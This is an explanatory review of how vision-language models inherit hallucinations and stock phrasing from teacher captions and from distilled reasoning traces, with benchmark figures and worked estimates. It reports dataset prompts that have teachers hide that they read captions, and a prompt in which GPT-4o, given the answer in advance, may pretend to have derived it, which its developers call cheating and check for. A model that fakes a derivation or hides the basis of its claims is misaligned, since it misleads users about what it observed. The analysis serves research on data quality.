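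GPT-4V sometimes relied on what it knew even when the image clearly contradicted it. In *HALLUSIONBENCH*, Guan, Liu and colleagues asked it the same question about an original image and an edited version. In one pair, they changed the Chinese text in an advertisement for Beijing roast duck to name a different region. GPT-4V still identified the dish as Beijing roast duck, and added that the characters at the top confirmed this. In another, they edited a triangle so that it was clearly no longer a triangle, and GPT-4V still answered that its angles add up to 180 degrees.

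Comparing the two answers helps separate two causes of error. If a model answers correctly for the original image and repeats that answer for the edited one, Guan, Liu and colleagues conclude that its knowledge overrode what was in the picture. If the answer changes but is still wrong, they attribute the error to poor perception. For example, GPT-4V correctly judged two lines to be equal in length, but when the researchers shortened one, it answered that the shortened line was longer. The published cases are illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common either cause is.

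The roast duck example also shows that a teacher able to read signs in an image can misquote them. Text-only teachers seldom quoted signs because captions seldom did. Yu, Yao and colleagues did not count misread text as a separate type of error, so their study gives no rate for it.

The 2024 paper *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* examined captions from several vision-language models and sorted their errors into colour, spatial relations, quantity and specific features. It found that errors make up a small part of each caption and that different models tend to make different errors. In one example, a model correctly mentioned envelopes, then added that they were "likely for mailing purposes". The paper attributes this to the language model, whose training text often mentions envelopes and mailing together.

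### Did the students hallucinate less?

*To See is to Believe* makes a fairly well-controlled comparison. It trained LLaVA-1.5 students with the usual recipe, but either replaced the LLaVA data with GPT-4V's conversations or used both. The short-answer data from older datasets stayed in the mixture. MM-Vet, in the last column, is another benchmark that GPT-4 grades.

| Student size | Teacher | POPE | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
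|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | GPT-4 | 85.9 | 1,511 | 63.4 | 30.5 |
| 7 billion | GPT-4V | 84.0 | 1,473 | 70.4 | 34.6 |
| 7 billion | Both | 86.0 | 1,528 | 67.0 | 31.5 |
| 13 billion | GPT-4 | 85.9 | 1,531 | 70.7 | 35.4 |
| 13 billion | GPT-4V | 85.3 | 1,572 | 76.7 | 40.2 |
| 13 billion | Both | 86.0 | 1,575 | 71.3 | 37.4 |

Students trained on GPT-4V's text gave much better free-form answers, as judged by GPT-4, but scored slightly lower on the hallucination benchmark POPE. Because POPE's labels contain errors, a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that GPT-4V's text made the students hallucinate more.

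POPE scores might also have failed to improve because the text-only GPT-4 already had labels for the kinds of object that POPE asks about. GPT-4V's main advantage was in colours, positions and text, which POPE doesn't test. The students also learned to answer yes-or-no questions largely from the older datasets, which were the same in all six runs.

HallusionBench covers some of what POPE leaves out, including charts, maps, illusions and edited text. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested several students on it, and higher scores are better. At 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.6 and ShareGPT4V scored 36.0. At 13 billion, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.5 and ShareGPT4V scored 39.0. The richer captions made no clear difference at the smaller size and came with a modest gain at the larger.

 

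The three students trained on ALLaVA's own data learned from the same GPT-4V text but were built on different language models. The Phi-2 student scored 24.8, the StableLM 2 student 25.3, and the Phi-3-mini student 48.1. The choice of language model therefore made a far larger difference to this score than the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4V did for LLaVA-1.5.

None of the three papers reports CHAIR scores or human counts of false statements in the students' long descriptions. They therefore omit the most important comparison, since the text-only GPT-4 had to guess most when writing long descriptions.

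Better captions can also cause errors if the student can't make out what they describe. One of the notices that GPT-4V quoted at the railway station has 17 words. ShareGPT4V-7B receives each image at 336 by 336 pixels, so if the notice takes up a tenth of the picture's width, it is only about 34 pixels wide, far too small for the student to read. Even if the quotation is accurate, a student trained on it learns to write out signs that it can't read. Yanuka and colleagues found that removing such details from human captions made a LLaVA student more accurate.

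### When students learn from a copy of the teacher

Most of the captions used to train ShareGPT4V-7B came from Share-Captioner, which was itself trained on captions from GPT-4V. Whether errors grow from one model to the next depends on what each model can see in the image and how it words its captions.

In the earlier example with 1,000 street scenes, a model that couldn't see the traffic lights learned from a perfect teacher to mention a light in 9% of scenes, and about 82 of its 90 mentions were false. If that model writes the captions for a student with perfect sight, the mentions are unrelated to the images, so the student learns only how often to mention a light. It also mentions one in 9% of scenes and makes about 82 false mentions, no more than the captioner did.

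The error can grow, however, if the captioner always picks its most probable word. As with the red bags in the earlier example, it can then make a frequent error every time, so the next student's training captions never give the right colour.

Chen, Li and colleagues did not measure whether Share-Captioner made more errors than GPT-4V. Besides the volunteers' vote, they compared the proportions of nouns, verbs and other word types in the two models' captions. These were nearly identical, but a false caption can have the same proportions as a true one. One Share-Captioner caption in the paper describes a clock tower with a clock face on each of its four sides. An ordinary photograph can't show all four sides of a tower, so the model must have inferred the rest.

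A better test comes from the Hunyuan team at Tencent. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, trained the same student on 20 million captions from different sources and then had it write captions itself. GPT-4o split each caption into details and checked them against the image. The table shows the share of captions in which it found no false detail:

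| Source of the training captions | Training captions | Student after pre-training | Student after brief instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 29.7% | 33.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, unmodified | 48.3% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 77.9% | 73.9% | 71.9% |

Recap-DataComp-1B is an older public collection of captions written by a vision-language model, and Hunyuan-Recap100M is Tencent's own collection. After pre-training, each student's error rate was within about four points of the rate in its training captions. The students therefore seem to have reproduced their teachers' error rates without making them much worse. The differences between students persisted after they all received the same instruction tuning.

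The comparison has some weaknesses. The training captions and the students' captions describe different images, and for Qwen2-VL-7B the images come from different collections, which may explain why that student looks so much better than its teacher. The students may also have written captions of different lengths. GPT-4o did all the checking, so errors it tends to miss are undercounted in every column.

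One student was pre-trained on alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. After pre-training, 68.4% of its captions had no false detail, but this fell to 39.3% after instruction tuning, probably because it had learned to write longer captions than before. After tuning, it did slightly worse than the student trained on Recap-DataComp-1B, so even captions with many errors prepared a student no worse than alt text did.

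### Caption teachers since 2025

Zhang and colleagues describe how a large developer made captions in 2025. GPT-4o described each image, then used the image's title to improve the description, adding names only if it could infer them from the picture. Its captions still contained "a significant number of hallucinations", so people reviewed them and kept 43,408. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on these, trained it further to prefer captions with fewer errors, and had it write 100 million captions. As with ShareGPT4V, an expensive model wrote a small set and a cheaper one wrote the rest, but here people corrected the small set before the cheaper model was trained on it.

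In the finished collection, GPT-4o judged 4.2% of details to be false, compared with 24.9% in Recap-DataComp-1B. Error rates like these mean little without a measure of how much the captions cover. In CapFusion, another older collection, 72.3% of captions are error-free, close to the 73.9% for the captions Tencent's model wrote for the same images. But CapFusion captions average only 2.6 details, compared with 6.9 for the model's, and 14% of those details are false, compared with 5.4%. The benchmark AMBER therefore reports a coverage score alongside its error rates. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) explains that this score is the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions.

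*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful figures for stronger models. Several models described 2,000 varied images in detail, and human annotators judged every sentence, setting aside those that nobody could verify from the image. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each made an error in 6.5% of their sentences, compared with about 26.5% for a captioner from the ShareGPT4V project.

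These rates describe captions the models wrote on request, not the contents of any particular training set. They suggest that a developer who switched from a 2023 captioner to a leading 2025 model could cut the share of false sentences by about three quarters. Long captions would still often contain an error. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence caption would have a 49% chance of containing at least one when 6.5% of sentences are false, and a 95% chance when 26.5% are.

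The types of error have changed less than the error rate. For many of the models, the most common errors were about attributes such as colour and texture. Misread text was the rarest type, with nearly 500 cases, perhaps only because few sentences quote text. The best models usually make small errors, such as a wrong detail or relation in an otherwise accurate sentence.

These errors also tend to be plausible. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with randomly chosen images, so that the picture gave no useful information, and measured how probable Llama 4 found each sentence. On average, it gave the false sentences a higher probability than the true ones. This fits the objects GPT-4V invented in living rooms. When a vision-capable teacher makes a mistake, it often writes something a language model would rate as probable without the image, and a student that starts from a similar language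 model needs little training to write the same.

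## Which habits of style do students copy, and when does style become false statement?

A student model learns from its teacher's captions both what to mention about a picture and how to word it. If nearly every caption ends with a sentence about atmosphere, the student learns to end with one too, whatever the picture shows. This is harmless if the sentence makes no claim about the image, but many stock phrases do make claims, which may be false for a given picture.

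### The habits

The ShareGPT4V paper by Chen and colleagues contains examples of all the common habits, from teachers and students alike:

| Habit | Writer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A set opening | GPT-4V | "The image captures a moment at a train station" |
| A tour of the picture | Share-Captioner | A tower on the left, a building on the right, water "in the foreground", cranes "in the background" |
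| Guessed moods and motives | Text-only GPT-4 | A backpack on a platform, "suggesting that someone may have set it down while waiting" |
| A closing remark on atmosphere | Share-Captioner | "the overall atmosphere of the image remains peaceful and serene" |
| Great length | Share-Captioner | 826 characters on average, about 16 times the length of a human COCO caption |
| Steady confidence | Share-Captioner | The number 2 on the side of a train, "indicating its carriage number" |
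| Agreement with the question | ShareGPT4V-7B | Asked what makes a photograph beautiful, it answers that "the image is beautiful due to the combination of elements" |

The confident tone often appears in inferences. Share-Captioner's caption about the train gives the blurred background as evidence both that the train is moving and that the photographer was on another train. Both could be true, but a background can also be blurred because the camera focused on something nearer.

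Agreeing with the questioner does no harm when the question asks for an opinion, such as whether a photograph is beautiful. The same habit produces an error when someone asks about the colour of a dog's collar and the picture has no dog. The LLaVA data probably gave students little practice in rejecting such questions, because GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers and was unlikely to ask about things missing from the image descriptions it was given.

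### A boy with a baseball bat

Chen and colleagues print five captions of one photograph. A COCO annotator described it as a young boy swinging a bat during a baseball game, and BLIP, LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4V and Share-Captioner wrote the other four captions. Share-Captioner could not have memorized GPT-4V's caption, because the photograph was not in its training data. Yet both models wrote that the spectators' presence "adds a sense of anticipation and excitement to the scene", and both put the player in a "vibrant red and white uniform". The colours may come from the photograph, but Share-Captioner must have learned the stock phrase about the spectators from other captions.

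LLaVA-1.5 learned to write long descriptions mainly from the text-only GPT-4, and its caption follows different formulas. It mentions a glove on the ground, "likely belonging to one of the players", just as GPT-4 guessed how a backpack got onto the station platform. It also places some people closer to the boy and others further away, similar to how GPT-4 placed one child in the middle of the platform and the others "scattered around".

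The table checks the main statements against the other captions of the same photograph.

| Statement | Writer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A young player has a bat | All five | Well supported |
| The uniform is red and white, and the helmet is black | GPT-4V, Share-Captioner | Probably right, since two models name the same colours |
| The swing has not started yet | GPT-4V | Doubtful, since the annotator, LLaVA-1.5 and Share-Captioner describe a swing in progress |
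| A ball is on its way | GPT-4V, Share-Captioner | Open; the ball may be in the picture, or the models may have inferred it from the game |
| The player's stance shows determination | GPT-4V | An interpretation that no photograph can confirm |
| The spectators are absorbed in the game | GPT-4V, Share-Captioner | Weak, since GPT-4V adds that their faces are too blurred to read |
| There is "intensity in his eyes" | Share-Captioner | None; no other caption mentions his eyes |
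| The helmet "gleams under the sunlight" | Share-Captioner | Open; no other caption mentions sunlight |
| A glove lies on the ground | LLaVA-1.5 | Open; no other caption mentions a glove |

GPT-4V described the spectators more cautiously than Share-Captioner did. It wrote that they "appear to be engrossed" and that the blur made their expressions impossible to discern. Share-Captioner wrote that their attention was "riveted on the unfolding drama" and didn't mention the blur. One example isn't enough to show that students generally lose their teacher's caution, but there is a plausible reason they might. A remark about the crowd's excitement suits almost any photograph of a game, but a student can learn when to mention blurred faces only if it can detect the blur.

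### How a stock phrase becomes an error

Some flourishes contain almost no information. When Share-Captioner writes that a green building adds "a splash of color", the only factual claim is that the building is green. But describing a helmet as gleaming under the sunlight is accurate only if the helmet is shiny and the sun is out, so the description is false if the day was overcast.

Guesses about moods are harder to classify, because a photograph seldom proves them wrong. They are still hallucinations if the image doesn't support them, but most measures, including CHAIR and HalDec-Bench, leave them out. A student could therefore copy all of its teacher's guesses about moods without changing its measured error rate.

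A habit can also produce checkable errors when every training caption is true, as with traffic lights that a student can't see. To use invented numbers, suppose 95 of 100 photographs of baseball games show spectators, and the teacher mentions them in exactly those 95 captions. A student that can't make out the small figures behind the fence learns to mention spectators in 95% of baseball pictures. If it then describes 100 photographs of practice sessions, only 20 of which show spectators, it will mention spectators in about 76 of the 80 that have none. The same thing can happen whenever descriptions have a fixed place for a detail that the student can't see.

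Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, offer some evidence that models do fill such places. They had LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 describe 500 COCO images and recorded how far into each description the invented objects came. Invented objects were more common towards the end. This could simply mean that errors build up as a text gets longer, so they made two changes to test that explanation:

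- They cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area, which left fewer objects to describe.
- They put two sentences about the image in the prompt and asked the model to describe other details.

Both changes made invented objects appear earlier, and the more description the prompt already contained, the earlier they appeared. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model invents objects when it has described all the ones it recognized but continues writing to complete the description.

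Each model also answered five different prompts about each image. On average, only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects involved an object that appeared in just one of the five answers. The models therefore tended to repeat the same wrong guess about an image rather than insert objects at random.

These results fit the idea of a slot that the model has to fill, but they don't show where the slot comes from, because Zheng and colleagues did not vary the training data. They also measured where errors occur, not how many there are.

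### Does a longer description contain more errors?

Longer descriptions offer more chances for error. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP's hallucination score on COCO is about ten times as high for long captions as for short ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) and Zheng and colleagues both find that invented objects become more frequent later in a caption.

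The pattern also appears outside everyday photographs. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested vision-language models on chest X-rays. Answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without one. If we picked one answer of each kind at random, the hallucinated one would be longer about 78% of the time. But part of this gap probably comes from the questions, since open-ended requests get longer answers and may also be harder. For narrowly targeted questions, which all got short answers, length did not help predict errors.

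Length does not determine the error rate, however. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) trained LLaVA-NeXT further to prefer more accurate answers. The retrained model hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%, while covering a comparable share of what was in the images.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, ran the most useful comparison for studying inherited habits. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), it trained the same 2-billion-parameter model in the same way on a curated and an uncurated version of a dataset. A language model then split the students' captions into claims, left out those about mood or intent, and compared the rest with human reference captions.

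| | Curated data | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length (characters) | 993 | 2,449 |
| False claims per caption | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Share of checkable claims that the references support | 83.3% | 81.5% |

The model and the training method were the same, so the difference in length must come from the data. Students clearly learn from it how much to write. But the curated data differed in more than length, so the experiment can't show the effect of shorter captions alone.

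The paper attributes the fall in false claims to brevity and describes the two students as similarly accurate per character. Its figures don't support the second point, since they work out at about 2.0 false claims per 1,000 characters for the short captions and 1.0 for the long ones. The two students are similarly accurate per claim. If about 17% of the checkable claims in the short captions and 18% of those in the long ones were false, each short caption had about 12 checkable claims and each long one about 13, although the student trained on the original data wrote two and a half times as much text.

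Extra length can therefore be mostly filler, and the strength of its apparent link to hallucination depends on the measure. DatologyAI also compared 14 models by counting the content words in each caption that were missing from the references. By that count, longer captions looked much less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between length and error rate. When the language model judged claims instead, accuracy did not track length. The judge never saw the images, so it could have missed errors that the reference captions don't address. Still, a student that adds empty phrases is less likely to make false statements than one that adds objects and colours.

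### Students copy style more easily than ability

The best-known evidence for this comes from text-only models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But on targeted tests, the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers did not cover well. The raters had mistaken confident, well-organized answers for correct ones. The students were weak by current standards, so the study doesn't show how much today's models can learn from a teacher.

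Share-Captioner shows a milder version of the same gap. The conference version of the ShareGPT4V paper adds an accuracy check that the first version lacked. Volunteers gave each caption one point for leaving out nothing important, one for inventing nothing, and one for getting attributes such as colour and size right. GPT-4V averaged 2.2 points and Share-Captioner 1.8, which Chen and colleagues describe as on par. But Share-Captioner failed an average of 1.2 criteria per caption, 50% more than GPT-4V's 0.8, although the two models used almost the same mix of word types. The scores combine omissions with false statements, so we can't tell how much of the difference is hallucination.

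A teacher's style can be distinctive enough to identify the teacher from the student's text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small older model, on text from one of five teachers. The tasks were summarizing, answering questions and following instructions. They looked for common sequences of four parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun. A simple classifier using these sequences identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for random guessing. The student had picked up the teacher's sentence structures even where it used other words, and the overall similarity between their wording was almost useless for identifying the teacher.

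Answer length can also help reveal which teacher a student model learned from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tests methods for identifying the teacher. The researchers cut the teachers' answers to 2,048 tokens before training, because differences in length would have made the task easier.

For images, the best evidence concerns the teachers. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL describe the same 10,000 images with the same three prompts. A classifier trained on most of the captions identified which model had written captions of other images 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People who first studied 50 examples picked the right model out of three 78% of the time.

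Each model's captions had characteristic phrases, such as "lighting suggests" for Claude, "slightly low angle" for Gemini, "image depicts" for GPT-4o and "central focus" for Qwen3-VL. But the differences went beyond phrasing. Tao and colleagues had another model paraphrase the captions from Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, and the classifier was still right more than 95% of the time. When they reduced each caption to keywords, it was right 93% of the time.

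The models differ in what they mention. Gemini used an average of 5.2 basic colour words per caption, and GPT-4o used 2.1. A student trained on Gemini's captions would presumably learn to name more colours, even for objects whose colour it can't make out. All three models shared other habits, which changing the teacher would not remove. For example, a small language model classified at least 86% of each model's captions as describing layers such as foreground and background.

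Tao and colleagues did not train students on the captions, so they did not measure how much of each pattern a vision-language student would copy. The results from text-only students, the length difference in DatologyAI's experiment and the shared sentence in the baseball captions suggest it would copy a good deal.

### Short and long answers in LLaVA-1.5

Students can learn more than one style and switch between them. InstructBLIP tended to give very short answers, even in conversation. In their paper on LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues blame training prompts that gave a question and a short answer without indicating the desired length. The model learned to answer questions about images in a word or two.

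LLaVA-1.5's short-answer data included a formatting instruction for this reason. The trained model gave short answers when a request included the instruction and long ones when it didn't.

The request can also affect how confidently a student answers. VizWiz, a test with photographs taken by blind people, includes questions that can't be answered from the picture. Liu and colleagues report that telling LLaVA-1.5 to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases raised its accuracy on these questions from 11% to 68%. They also showed it a picture of a beach, asked what was happening in the desert, and told it to point out any mistake in the question. It replied that there was no desert. So the student could often detect that a question was unanswerable or mistaken, but its usual style was to answer anyway.

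### The case for detailed, uniform captions

Developers have good reasons to want this style. Chen and colleagues extended their swap of LLaVA-1.5's 23,000 detailed descriptions to other kinds of text, using the 7-billion-parameter student. Higher scores are better:

| Source of the 23,000 examples | MMBench | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only GPT-4, detailed descriptions | 64.3 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
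| BLIP-2, short captions | 63.7 | 28.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4V, questions and answers | 65.0 | 31.8 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4V, detailed captions | 65.3 | 34.0 | 71.6 |

Short captions gave the worst results on all three tests, even compared with descriptions that GPT-4 had partly guessed. Writing less to avoid errors therefore lowers scores. The differences are largest on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, where the GPT-4 grader may reward the style itself.

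Detailed answers also tell the user more. In DatologyAI's tests, Qwen3.5-2B wrote longer captions than the student trained on curated data and mentioned 80% of the things it was supposed to find, compared with the student's 67%. But only 80% of Qwen3.5-2B's captions got at least seven in ten checkable claims right, compared with 90% of the student's.

A uniform style could make training easier too. Suppose half of the captions, chosen at random, open with "The image captures" and the other half with "In this photo". Even a perfect student can't predict which opening a caption will have, and this adds an average of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to its loss per caption. If all captions open the same way, that part of the loss disappears, and a larger share of the remaining loss depends on the picture.

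This advantage may be small in practice. Chen and colleagues also added about 8,000 captions written by people, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro or Share-Captioner, all for the same images, to LLaVA-1.5's training data. The benefits were similar for all four sources. People presumably write less uniformly than a single model, so the detail in the captions probably helped more than uniform style.

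## How do invented observations get into distilled reasoning traces?

Some steps in a reasoning trace report what is in the image, such as "the red dots trend downward", and others draw conclusions from earlier steps. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) calls these perception steps and reasoning steps. A perception step that reports something the image doesn't show becomes a *fabricated visual premise* for everything that depends on it.

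Developers usually distill traces from a stronger teacher model. Some teachers work without the image, others receive it, and a few also receive the correct answer in advance. Many developers then keep only the traces with correct final answers, which removes some false observations but lets many through.

### The text-only recipe returns

In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that writes long reasoning traces that check and correct earlier steps. Developers of vision-language models wanted their students to reason this way, but R1 accepts only text. Liu and colleagues had solved the same problem with GPT-4 in 2023 by describing the images in words.

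Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, built the VLAA-Thinking dataset this way. After collecting images with questions and answers from existing datasets, they processed most of them in four steps:

1. GPT-4o looks at the image and writes a detailed caption.
2. R1 gets the caption and the question, and writes a trace and an answer.
3. GPT-3.5 replaces phrases that mention the caption.
4. GPT-3.5 compares the answer with the dataset's reference answer, and the developers discard the example if the two don't match.

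The paper's main text names GPT-4o for the first step and GPT-3.5 for the third, but its appendix names GPT-4-Turbo for both. Only the appendix names GPT-3.5 for the fourth step.

The captions are much more detailed than the five COCO sentences that GPT-4 received in 2023. The prompt calls for colours, shapes, textures and positions, and for a word-for-word copy of any text. But it doesn't include the question, so the captioner can't choose details based on it. If the caption omits a detail needed for the answer, R1 has to infer it or answer without it.

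R1's prompt tells it to answer as if it were looking at the image and includes the rule "Never mention that you are reading text or captions." When information is unclear, R1 should respond "as if there are visual limitations", for example with "It appears that...". R1 can therefore respond to a gap in the caption by suggesting that the image is hard to make out, even if the image is clear.

The third step can turn a true statement into a false one. GPT-3.5 has instructions to change "The description says..." to "The image shows..." and leave nearly everything else alone. If the captioner misreads a side of a triangle as 8 cm, "The description says the side is 8 cm" is true, but the rewritten version, "The image shows that the side is 8 cm", is false. GPT-3.5 gets only the text, so it can't check the claim against the image.

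Chen, Tu and colleagues excluded one set of geometry problems, GeoQA170K, from the fine-tuning data because of "persistent hallucination issues during captioning". They instead used 6,499 of its problems for reinforcement learning, which needs no captions because the student writes its own traces and is rewarded for correct answers.

The finished fine-tuning set has 126,413 examples. About 37% of them came directly from an older dataset, LLaVA-CoT, and did not go through these steps.

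### Two traces from a teacher without the image

One of the printed examples shows a computer-generated scene of simple objects. The question is how many objects remain after subtracting all balls, and the answer is 3. R1's trace lists a large blue metal sphere, two small red metal cylinders and a small brown one, then subtracts the sphere from these four objects.

R1 then appears to check its work. It writes that it should make sure "there are no other balls mentioned", and the next sentence begins "The image only refers to the sphere". An image doesn't refer to anything, so this sentence was probably about the caption before GPT-3.5 rewrote it. The student learns to present R1's rereading of a text as a second look at the picture.

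Checking the final answer also tests very little of what the trace reports. The answer is right if exactly three objects aren't balls, so the trace would still pass if the cylinders were actually cubes, the red ones were green, and all of them were somewhere else in the scene.

In the second example, the question is how a ratio in a chart from a physics paper changes with the repetition rate of a laser at a wavelength of 1030 nanometres. R1 first guesses that the red dots stand for this wavelength, because a curve in another panel has the same colour. It then writes that, "from what I can see", the red dots fall as the repetition rate rises, and correctly chooses the option that the ratio decreases. One of the worked examples for the LLaVA data in 2023 contained almost the same phrase as "from what I can see".

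R1's guess about the colours may well be right. But if the blue squares stood for 1030 nanometres and also trended downward, R1 would have read the wrong data and still chosen the correct option.

### Other descriptions for text-only teachers

In *Vision-R1*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to lose less information when converting images to text. They first gave a vision-language model the image, the question and the correct answer, and had it write a description with some reasoning. They then gave it the image and question again, along with this first text, and had it write a new description with "all the necessary details of the image to answer the question correctly". R1 reasoned from that new description. They kept the traces with the correct final answer and used rules to remove logically inconsistent ones, which left 200,000.

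The new description is more likely to contain what R1 needs, which addresses a weakness of VLAA-Thinking's captions. However, the correct answer is supplied at the first step. If the model can't read a length in a diagram but knows that the area is 24, it may report a length that gives an area of 24. R1 would then calculate 24 from the invented length, and the trace would pass the filter because the error produced the correct answer. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

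R1-Onevision, also from early 2025, takes a similar approach. Its subtitle calls the method "cross-modal formalization", which means converting an image's content into formal text that a language model can reason about.

Developers still use text-only teachers, although strong models that accept images are now easy to get. Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did so in *SpatialChain* because they wanted traces they could check. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a photograph with their attributes and spatial relations. They told it to reason "as if directly observing the image" and forbade it to mention the graph. They kept a trace if its answer matched the reference, which left 28,350 training examples out of 30,000 attempts.

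A scene graph is better evidence than a caption by another model, and anyone can later check the trace against it. But Sousa and colleagues did not check every step this way before releasing the data. They acknowledge that their filter "verifies the conclusion, not each intermediate step".

### Teachers that see the image

A vision-capable teacher can write the whole trace itself, which avoids losing information when an image is turned into a caption. LLaVA-CoT, from late 2024, is an early dataset of such traces, each written in four fixed stages. Later developers reused it widely. It supplied more than a third of VLAA-Thinking's fine-tuning data. Vision-R1's first step gives a vision-language model the image, question and answer together, an idea Huang, Jia and colleagues credit to LLaVA-CoT and another project.

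*MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B, on a much larger scale. The teacher had to extract all the relevant information from the image, set up the problem, solve it and validate the solution. It wrote 2.3 million traces, of which 1.8 million remained after filtering. Of these, 79% are about mathematics and only 2% are about general images or text in images.

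The filters removed traces that had the wrong format, contained fewer than 100 words or repeated long passages. For questions with a reference answer, another filter compared that answer with the teacher's final answer. It removed roughly 20% of the examples, which Lin and colleagues describe as containing "potential hallucinations or incorrect reasoning traces". None of these filters checked individual reasoning steps against the image.

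This route has fewer sources of error than VLAA-Thinking's, because no second model has to guess what a caption left out. But the teacher can still misread the image, as GPT-4V did when it wrote captions. A misreading in a trace can also do more damage than one in a caption, because later steps build on it.

### Teachers that know the answer

Some questions are too hard for the teacher, and discarding all of them would leave mostly easy ones. A developer can avoid this by giving the teacher the answer and having it write the steps that lead to it. GPT-4o wrote the traces this way for *MMAT-1M*, a dataset of about 1.09 million question-answer pairs, with help from tools that caption images, detect objects and read text.

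*MMAT-1M* includes the full prompt, which instructs GPT-4o that "you are merely using reasoning to approach the standard answer" and forbids it to use that answer directly or mention the words "standard answer". A trace that follows these instructions will look like a solution whether or not GPT-4o could have found the answer on its own.

The developers knew about this risk and had GPT-4o review its traces with a second prompt. They wrote in the prompt that the tools or the model itself may be too weak to find the answer, and that as a result "you pretend in your final reasoning conclusion that you have derived the correct answer." They called this cheating and asked GPT-4o to explain any case it found. This is a sensible precaution, but GPT-4o was reviewing its own work. If it had misread a sign when writing the trace, it could easily misread it again.

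The recipes differ mainly in who looks at the image and whether any model has the answer before the trace exists:

| Dataset | Source of information about the image | Writer of the trace | Answer supplied in advance? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinking | Caption by GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | No | Final answer |
| Vision-R1 | Description by a vision-language model | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, to the model that describes the image | Final answer, with rules against inconsistent logic |
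| SpatialChain | Scene graph | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Final answer |
| MMFineReason | The image | Qwen3-VL-235B | No | Final answer, with rules on format, length and repetition |
| MMAT-1M | The image and several tools | GPT-4o | Yes | Review by GPT-4o |

### Why a right answer doesn't vouch for the steps

Filtering traces by their final answer alone takes little effort and removes some of those with invented observations. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 traces and misreads the image in 200 of them. It still reaches the right answer in 40% of the misread traces, compared with 90% of the other 800. The filter keeps 80 misread traces and 720 others, so the share that rests on a false observation falls from 20% to 10%. The filter also discards 80 traces in which the teacher read the image correctly but made a mistake later.

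In general, let $m$ be the share of traces that misread the image, $a$ the chance that such a trace reaches the right answer, and $b$ the same chance for the other traces. The share of kept traces with a false observation is then

$$\frac{ma}{ma + (1-m)\,b}.$$

The filter helps only to the extent that $a$ is smaller than $b$, and this depends on the question. The next table keeps $m$ at 20% and $b$ at 90%, and changes only $a$:

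| Type of question or error | $a$ | Kept traces with a false observation |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a number that a misreading almost never produces | 2% | 0.6% |
| There are four options, and a misreading leads to a random choice | 25% | 6% |
| The answer is yes or no, and a misreading leads to a random choice | 50% | 12% |
| The misread detail has no bearing on the answer | 90% | 20% |

The filter is therefore good at catching a misread length in a geometry problem with a numerical answer, but it can't catch a wrong colour in a counting problem. About 93% of SpatialChain's training questions have yes-or-no answers, so its filter tests the reasoning steps only weakly. The scene graph should still make errors rarer in the first place.

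Guesses are also often better than random. Sousa and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that cups are usually on tables. It can answer a question about a cup's position without locating the cup, and it will usually be right. A false observation that fits the usual pattern is therefore more likely to get through than a strange one. Such errors are also the easiest for a student to learn, as with the objects that GPT-4V invented in living rooms.

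If the teacher is given the answer in advance, nearly every trace ends correctly, so $a$ and $b$ are both close to 100% and checking the final answer removes almost no traces. The teacher may also misread more images than it would without the answer, because it may be biased toward reporting details that lead to that answer.

In one example from *MMAT-1M*, a student trained on the data had to read the text in an image, and its text-reading tool returned "ADEDNI". The student wrote that the text might be "CALIFORNIA", based on "the context and common knowledge", and it was right. The correct answer doesn't show whether the student read the word in the image, which it could also see, or guessed a word that often appears in pictures.

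We also can't infer the number of false observations from how much a filter removes. The filter in the first example discards 200 of 1,000 traces, or 20%, about the same share as MMFineReason's filter. Suppose instead that the teacher misreads half of the images, 70% of those traces still end correctly, and $b$ is 90%. The filter again discards 20%, but 44% of the kept traces now contain a false observation.

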